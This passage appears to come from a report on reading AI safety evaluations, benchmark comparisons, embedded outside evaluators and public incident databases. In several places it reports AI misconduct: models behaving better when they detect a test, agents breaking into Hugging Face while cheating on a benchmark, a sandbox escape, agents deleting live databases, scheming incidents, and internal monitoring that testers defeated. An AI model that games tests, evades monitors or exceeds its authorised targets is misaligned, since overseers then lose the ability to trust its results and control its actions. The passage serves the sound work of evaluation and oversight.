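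Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of reusing exams with a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle the same problems with large numbers. Their review recommends that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, exclude unrelated skills, check for problems seen in training, analyse the model's errors and explain why the test is valid. A reader without time to go through all this can check whether a few sample tasks match the benchmark's name.

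Results can also fail to carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several AI agents working together.

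### Whether the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Tests of skill are less affected, since a model can't easily fake a skill it lacks, though it may perform below its ability.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. These models are now old. The researchers also asked them directly, so the result shows that models could recognise tests but doesn't show that they behaved differently because of it.

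More recent work suggests that some do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment during its tests. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. It warned that a future model that showed much less bad behaviour could be more worrying if it had only learned to avoid detection.

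This makes it hard to interpret a perfect score for good behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and announced the result at Astra's launch. A reader would want to know how often Astra suspected it was being tested, and how many attempts there were. Zero failures in 10 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%, while zero in 1,000 would be compatible with a rate of at most about 0.4%.

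### What developers disclose

Readers can answer these questions only if developers publish the relevant details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test relates to and what score would cause concern, and give an example task. It should also describe how it scored the answers, which version of the model it tested, and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. It should report the results with a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human performance, and explain how they affected its conclusion about risk. A three-page template is meant to make this easier.

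STREAM is voluntary, and developers' reports have often lacked this detail. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered these the only evaluations with clearly interpretable results, because the companies gave too little information about the others to show what a given level of performance meant. Epoch AI did not grade the companies against STREAM, so this is only indirect evidence of how well they comply. STREAM also began with benchmarks, which developers already report best, so full compliance would still leave much of the missing detail unreported.

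Developers differ in how much they test as well as in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) because OpenAI ran a broad set of evaluations and used outside testers. The index gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall.

### Who ran the test

| Who tests | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish |
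|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | None | The developer decides |
| Outside testers before release | The model, and sometimes its reasoning or internal documents | Varies; some take no payment | Often subject to the developer's review |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Non-profit; takes no payment for risk assessments | No prior approval; limited redactions |
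| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | Agreed in advance for each project | Outside organisations; no common terms | Redactions and other limits |

Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, but they also want to release them. Outside testers bring other expertise and have less reason to want a good result. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4. The external tests it arranged for GPT-5 included tests of deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

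Outsiders can also check a developer's reasoning without running tests. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions. Reviewers can find weak arguments this way, but they depend on what the developer provides.

Access is of limited use to outside reviewers if they have too little time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

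### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can see some of what its employees see. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Both companies then tried to keep strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

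Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can also say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

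Few evaluators have those rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

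Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays and already ran a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

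OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
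- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources OpenAI may give assessors, depending on the project. But none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no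 standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the four assessors good choices but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Under the publication terms he quotes, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

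Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

### Dependence on developers

Every outside evaluator described here needs the developer's permission, so a company can choose evaluators it expects to be friendly, keep the scope narrow, or not invite a critic back. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but it gives the company some control over when the public finds out.

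In its evaluation of Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators that depend on companies for access have still published criticism of them. METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after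 three weeks of trying to defeat it. METR also has less to lose than a paid contractor would if it upsets a company. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although companies do provide free access and computing credits.

These examples show that some criticism gets published, but not how much is blocked, because the public doesn't see blocked findings. Blocking is most dangerous for claims about training and internal use. Once a company releases a model, other testers can pay to use it and check many of the claims about its abilities, but only people with inside access can examine how the company trained the model or what the model did on the company's own computers.

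Readers can allow for this by weighting criticism more heavily than praise when the developer controls access. An evaluator risks future access by criticising its host, and a favourable report may leave out whatever the host did not show or would not allow. METR's reassurance about OpenAI's ability to detect dangerous behaviour in Sol relied partly on incidents OpenAI chose to share. The same reassurance would be stronger under METR's current terms at Anthropic, which let it look for incidents itself and publish what it finds.

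## How are results from many evaluations put side by side?

Readers usually want to compare a result with others, for example to see whether a new model is more capable than the last. Copying scores from system cards, papers and leaderboards into one table works badly, because two scores with the same label may come from different tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model. Its published scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers used different harnesses.

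Differences in model version and test settings also make scores hard to compare. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and claimed that the second scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran that model 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributed the gap to settings but could not find the exact cause, because testers often don't report their prompt or their temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

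Even the same model output can get different scores, depending on how testers calculate them. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. Some testers average the model's error over words, and others over tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 8.79 when averaging over words and 5.47 when averaging over tokens.

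A table can't include unpublished results. If a developer tests a model on ten benchmarks and reports only the six on which it did well, the table will omit the four weaker scores.

### What a record has to include

Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for evaluation results. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study evaluation, built it, and about 150 researchers gave feedback on the format. Each record has up to five parts.

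| Part | Contents | Mistake it helps a reader avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether they also made the model | Taking a developer's claim for an independent result |
| Model | The model's name, and the service or software that ran it | Treating two versions as one |
| Settings | Temperature, number of samples and so on | Comparing a careful run with a quick one |
| Result | The measure, its range, its uncertainty and whether high is good | Reading 0.31 the same way on a toxicity test and a coding test |
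| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, outputs and the score for each question | Missing the reason why two scores differ |

Comparing individual answers can reveal problems that average scores don't show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public test suite, and compared each answer with the official record. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another test, the two runs had used different questions even though they followed the same procedure.

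Most published results lack much of this information. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the database's 31 reporting formats equally, they found that every record included the model's name, but only 23% included the temperature and 27% the service or software that ran the model. The database accepts incomplete records because a strict rule would exclude most existing results. The field list in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) requires the testing software but makes the date of the test optional. A shared format makes missing information easier to see, but only the original testers can supply it.

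### The main collections

Three collections of evaluation results stood out in late 2026. Epoch AI publishes a benchmarking hub and a combined index, and lists the index's sources in *Included benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes its own index in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Every Eval Ever is by far the largest of the three, with more than 200,000 results by May 2026.

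| Collection | Tests it runs | Scores it copies | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 13 of 59 benchmarks | 32 benchmarks from outside leaderboards, 14 from developers' reports | Almost none; a separate index covers hacking ability |
| Artificial Analysis' index | All nine of its evaluations | None | No dedicated safety test |
| Every Eval Ever | None | Results for 2,273 benchmarks and 22,235 models | Whatever contributors submit |

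When an organization runs the tests itself, scores are easier to compare because every model gets the same questions under similar settings. Readers can also inspect the work. For most of its own tests, Epoch AI stores the prompt, answer and score for every question. But uniform rules can produce misleading scores. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to put its answer in the required form.

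Artificial Analysis also uses AI models as graders. Its largest office-work test, which carries 15% of the index, uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which have models in the ranking. Each panel has three different judges to reduce favouritism. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when it changed some of its grading models in August 2026, most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. A 2.7-point change is enough to reorder two closely ranked models.

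Nearly all of this material concerns capability. Epoch AI's list of 59 benchmarks includes two on hacking, but no well-known test of deception, sabotage or refusal of harmful requests. The Artificial Analysis index gives 5% of its weight to avoiding false answers and another 5% to a test of office software in which a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone. Every Eval Ever can store toxicity scores as easily as coding scores, but only if someone submits them. A government evaluator who wants to compare how often models deceive their users still has to work mainly from system cards and separate papers.

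### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even a database that recorded every result would have many gaps, because few models are tested on the same benchmarks. Testers stop using old benchmarks that have become too easy, and new ones are too hard to separate older models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The team worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind and included Rohin Shah, who had founded the Alignment Newsletter.

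Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale. It comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

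A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best match the known scores. This allows a comparison between two models that never took the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both tests have a slope of 0.1 and that the easy one has a difficulty of 130.

| Invented model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 88% | not taken | 150 |
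| Birch | not taken | 62% | 155 |
| Cedar | 73% | 27% | 140 |

Cedar took both tests, so its scores can be used to place them on the same scale. Rearranging the formula shows that a score s puts a model ln(s/(1 − s))/α points above the test's difficulty. Cedar's 73% on the easy test puts it 10 points above 130, at 140. Its 27% on the hard test puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 150. Ash's 88% on the easy test puts it 20 points above 130, at 150. Birch's 62% on the hard test puts it 5 points above 150, at 155. Birch therefore ranks above Ash despite its much lower raw score, and the formula predicts that it would get about 92% on the easy test.

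The comparison between Ash and Birch depends entirely on Cedar. If Cedar had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored only 62%, its capability would be 135 and the hard test's difficulty 145. Birch would then fall to 150, level with Ash, even though neither model's score had changed. Real estimates are less sensitive to one misleading score because many models connect the benchmarks, and Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four usable scores.

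The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Its scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues looked for the single set of values with the smallest errors, but the current version uses Bayesian statistics to give a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini at its medium setting an ECI of about 142. The model scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the harder FrontierMath.

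Some evidence suggests that the scale measures something real. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Epoch AI has since added those time horizons to the index, so repeating the check on the current version would be partly circular.

### What a single number leaves out

A single number works best when a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues found clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Other indexes also combine uneven scores. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, an average that includes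 40.6 for office work and 13.0 for science.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues think theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI still includes SWE-bench Verified in the ECI, although it has rated the benchmark "Flawed". It also takes each model's highest score across different settings to find its upper limit, so models tested at more settings probably gain some advantage by chance.

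For broad questions, the choice of index may matter less. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the ECI for its main analysis and then the Artificial Analysis index, which covered 55% of its 18,574 papers. The results for two of its hypotheses had the same direction with both indices.

Scores also change between editions. Epoch AI warns that new data can shift a model's ECI even if nobody has retested the model, because it estimates everything together. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. In September 2026, version 4.3 gave 30% of the weight to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. By November, version 5 had replaced that category with office work and given all four categories equal weight. A trend drawn through scores from different editions is therefore unreliable.

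For safety readers, the ECI's largest omission is how models behave. The current ECI requires every benchmark to have a positive slope, so a more capable model must have a higher expected score. That is reasonable for an exam, but a more capable model may be either more or less likely to deceive its users or go beyond its instructions, so tests of such behaviour do not fit the formula well. Two models with an ECI of 150 could differ greatly in safety, and some risks have no benchmark at all.

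Epoch AI has built a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 hacking benchmarks. It helps find models that are unusually good at hacking for their general capability. It can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general capability, because the method scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

### When developers choose which scores to show

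The best evidence on selective submission comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and withdraw the scores they did not want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

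Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions can raise a model's score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that chance typically moves a model's rating by 10 points in either direction. The highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would then be rated about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real because the company has found a better model. The part due to luck shrinks if the leaderboard collects enough new votes on the chosen version.

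Private testing gives companies data too. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The result shows how much such data could help, but does not prove that any company used it that way.

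Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. They recommended that the Arena ban score withdrawals and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three.

LMArena promised improvements in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but disputed several of the paper's figures. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues put the share of open-source models at about 9%, while LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the gap seems to come from definitions, because the paper counted fully open-source models separately from those whose developers release only the trained weights. Its estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

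The organisers also said they published a score only for the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not answer the main criticism, since a company could still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored highest. I think he is right. The rule stops a company from advertising the score of a model it never releases, but the public still can't see how many versions the company tested before releasing one.

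The ECI excludes ratings like the Arena's because its formula needs scores between 0 and 100%. Selective reporting can still affect it through the 14 benchmarks whose scores come from developers. Epoch AI says its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they report unflattering results too. That is true of Epoch AI's own tests, but Chatbot Arena, also an independent leaderboard, let some companies withdraw their scores.

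## What do public incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Researchers and policymakers rely heavily on public incident databases to learn what goes wrong once people use a model, which evaluation results cannot show. These databases draw on the news and other open sources. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. It launched in 2020. By January 2026 it held more than 5,000 incident reports, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026).

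### From a news story to a record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how the database's editors work. In one of its examples, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. A record would start with someone submitting a news story about the event. The submission form has fields for the story's web address, title, author, date and full text, and for the incident's number if the incident is already in the database.

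An editor then checks five things:

- The source describes a specific event.
- It identifies an AI system.
- The system helped cause the harm.
- There was real harm, or something outside the system narrowly prevented it.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

The editor treats an AI system as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. A delayed ambulance meets this test, but a leak of data that a company had collected for an AI project does not if ordinary security failures caused the leak.

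If the event qualifies, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. Editors record public allegations without judging whether each one is true, so titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly". They leave these words out when the company has admitted the facts or a court or regulator has formally found them. A reader of the robotaxi record would therefore learn that a source said it blocked the ambulance, but would have to open the source to judge the evidence.

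The editor dates the record to the day of the event. If nobody knows the day, the editor may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report instead. The editor then adds labels for who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and what kind of system it was. Specific labels are paired with general ones, such as a company's name with "automated driving systems", so that readers can find similar cases.

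When a second newspaper covers the blocked ambulance, or a regulator investigates, the editor adds the new document to the same record. A separate harm gets its own record, even if it arose from the same story. In February 2026, an AI coding agent reportedly published a post attacking a volunteer who maintains the software library Matplotlib. Ars Technica then retracted an article about the episode because it attributed apparently AI-generated quotations to him. The database has one record for the agent's post and another for the article.

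Editors should revise a published record if later reporting undermines an important claim, for example that a video was AI-generated. They may remove the record from the incident collection if nothing still supports the claim that AI was involved.

### Events that are hard to count

The rules work well for a blocked ambulance, but many events have less clear boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes four recurring difficulties.

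Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. The database has a single record for the scandal, though its editors could have treated each family's case as a separate incident.

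Repeated failures cause a similar problem. Investigators sometimes group more than a dozen car crashes together without giving enough detail to separate them. A popular chatbot can also make the same mistake with thousands of people. The database can list a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, causes and harms are similar, but nobody could list every repeat.

Other harms affect a whole society without a clear individual victim. One record concerns claims that YouTube recommended more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted an election result. In 2024, the editors chose to include such cases. Under the 2026 guide, which seems stricter, editors should not count a statistical pattern as an incident unless the source identifies actual events. The editors may therefore have used slightly different rules to count incidents in the two years.

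The fourth difficulty is that editors working from public sources seldom know which version of a model was running or how it was set up. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company involved may not have kept the necessary logs, so mandatory reporting would not remove this uncertainty.

People also disagree about how to label the same incident. Researchers who developed a classification of harms for the database reduced this disagreement with clearer definitions and examples, but could not eliminate it. By 2024 they had labelled only 214 incidents, so statistics based on those labels left out more than two thirds of the database.

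### Other collections

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a news monitor that uses language models for most of the tasks editors perform at the AIID. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service called Event Registry handles over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small model filters out those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) or unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

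The OECD does not verify the news stories. Its monitor can count one event twice, because articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry. If a family sues months after a death, the monitor may list the lawsuit as a new event, while an AIID editor would add it to the existing record.

According to Paeth and colleagues, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository draws on similar public reports but uses different methods. It also covers controversies, so a public dispute about a system can belong there even without a specific harmful event. This difference in scope is easy to overlook. For example, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) has "controversies" in its title but charts data from the AIID.

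The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looks for cases that journalists may never cover. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which users shared screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. Software screened the posts and scored them out of nine for evidence of scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers or users do not want) or related behaviour. From 183,420 transcripts, the method identified 698 separate incidents that scored at least five.

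Those 698 incidents include some that are not scheming. A coding agent that openly ignored an instruction could count as "scheming-related", because disobedience may be an early sign of something worse. The evidence also varies in quality, since the researchers say that screenshots can be faked, unlike links to a chatbot company's own copy of a conversation.

| Collection | Source | What counts as one | Who checks | Latest figures |
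|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | News, court filings and other public documents | A specific event or connected series of events | Human editors | 1,470 incident numbers assigned by the end of April 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News outlets | A group of articles that models judge to describe one event | Language models | 435 incidents in January 2026; six-month average of 326 a month |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Posts on X | An episode that scores at least five out of nine | Software, with researchers examining individual cases | 698 from October 2025 to March 2026; reportedly 1,664 by August |

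The OECD figures in the table come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The average it reports is equivalent to about 11 incidents a day. The OECD's own page gives the monitor's daily count of incidents and hazards as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The Centre's August total is less reliable than the March figure because it comes from an anonymous summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

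### Why the totals cannot be added

The same events could add hundreds of incidents to one collection, one to another and none to a third. In August 2026, the press reported that the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, had recorded over 300 incidents in July. The OECD's monitor picked up the story and lists all of those incidents as one, under *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The AIID would probably not count the story, since its guide normally excludes totals that editors cannot break down into identifiable events.

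The collections also overlap. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the owner may post a screenshot on X and a newspaper may write about it. All the collections could then record the event, and adding their totals would count it several times. To produce a combined total, someone would have to match the records one by one and choose a single definition of an incident.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

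The AI Index, Stanford's yearly report on AI, takes its main incident count from the AIID. It reports 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of about 55% each year. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that documented harm is accelerating, and calls them severe underestimates. The databases probably miss most harm, but if they miss a smaller share each year, the count will rise faster than the harm does.

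The count depends roughly on four things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that become public × share of public cases that editors record

Suppose that use, publicity and the editors' coverage each grow by 16% in a year, while the risk per use stays the same. The count will grow by 56% and total harm by only 16%. This example is invented, but it shows how modest changes in several factors could produce an increase as large as the one in the AI Index.

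The editors' own searches affect the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AIID added 109 incidents from February to April 2026. At that pace it would add 436 in a year, another large increase on 362, but the increase would partly reflect Atherton's search for incidents that the database had missed. Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and southeastern Europe, and many of the new records describe older events, including fake medical advertisements in Croatia and Bulgaria from 2024 and one Croatian case from 2023.

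Counting incidents by event date avoids mistaking older incidents for new harm, but past totals keep changing. At least eight of the 109 incidents happened in 2024, so the total for that year has probably risen since the AI Index reported 233. The total for 2025 will also grow as editors find more cases. The yearly increase therefore depends partly on when someone downloads the data.

The searches also changed which kind of harm seemed most common. Scams that used synthetic media, such as fake videos of doctors, were the largest group, with 22 incidents. At least nine of those came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Without them, the group would have had 13 incidents, and political misinformation, with 16, might have come first.

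Press attention affects the OECD's figures even more directly, because the monitor can only find what journalists publish. The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more or less dangerous. The share, for example, also falls when newspapers print more stories about AI companies' profits. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some received a growing share of coverage while others received less. These changes are useful for studying the press, but a theme can get less coverage while the harm continues.

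To allow for changes in attention, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in posts discussing scheming. Monthly incidents in their collection increased 4.9-fold between October and March, while the posts increased only 1.7-fold, so public interest in scheming alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Growing use of AI agents might explain it, because more agents doing more work would produce more failures even if each agent were no less reliable. The later jump from June to July is harder to interpret, because news of the July attack on Hugging Face may have made users more likely to notice and post about similar behaviour.

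Measuring risk requires knowing how much people use the systems, such as how many miles robotaxis drive or how many tasks agents attempt. The databases lack this information for AI as a whole, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against using incident counts to compare safety without it. A widely used product can have more recorded incidents than a dangerous one with few users.

A survey can avoid part of this problem because it also includes organisations that had no incidents. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, so affected organisations seem to have had more incidents each. The figures are self-reported, exclude China and do not adjust for how much each organisation used AI.

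### What the databases miss

Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and news in English. It is likely to miss harm to marginalised groups and harm that happens inside private organisations or through routine administration. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their own failures. The OECD's monitor uses news in many languages, which reduces the bias towards English, but it still only covers incidents that journalists have reported. The Observatory depends on X users, many of whom work with AI or are already interested in its risks.

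The AIID deliberately leaves out some of the events that matter most to AI safety researchers. It normally excludes failures that stay inside a test, and it does not usually count a near miss if the system's own safeguards worked as designed. Claude Mythos 5.1's escape from its sandbox would probably not qualify, since Anthropic's account describes no harm to anyone. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify because it reached a real company. Researchers who want to study early signs of dangerous behaviour also have to read system cards.

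Incident databases can also be slow. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a report may take days, weeks or months to enter one. That is fast enough for research but too slow for officials responding to an emergency.

### What they are good for

Despite these problems, readers can use the databases to find precedents, and one well-documented case can improve a design even if many others are missing. A researcher building a monitor for coding agents can look up earlier failures and read the original accounts of what the agent did and what permissions it had. The AIID also lets users find incidents by a system's purpose, its technical method and the way it failed.

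The databases can also reveal new kinds of failure. Among the 109 incidents added in early 2026, Atherton noticed a cluster of seven in which AI agents or workflow tools caused trouble during ordinary work. One agent reportedly deleted a company's live database while working in its test environment. Another deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. Developers can use these cases to decide what to test for, although seven cases can't show how often agents fail this way.

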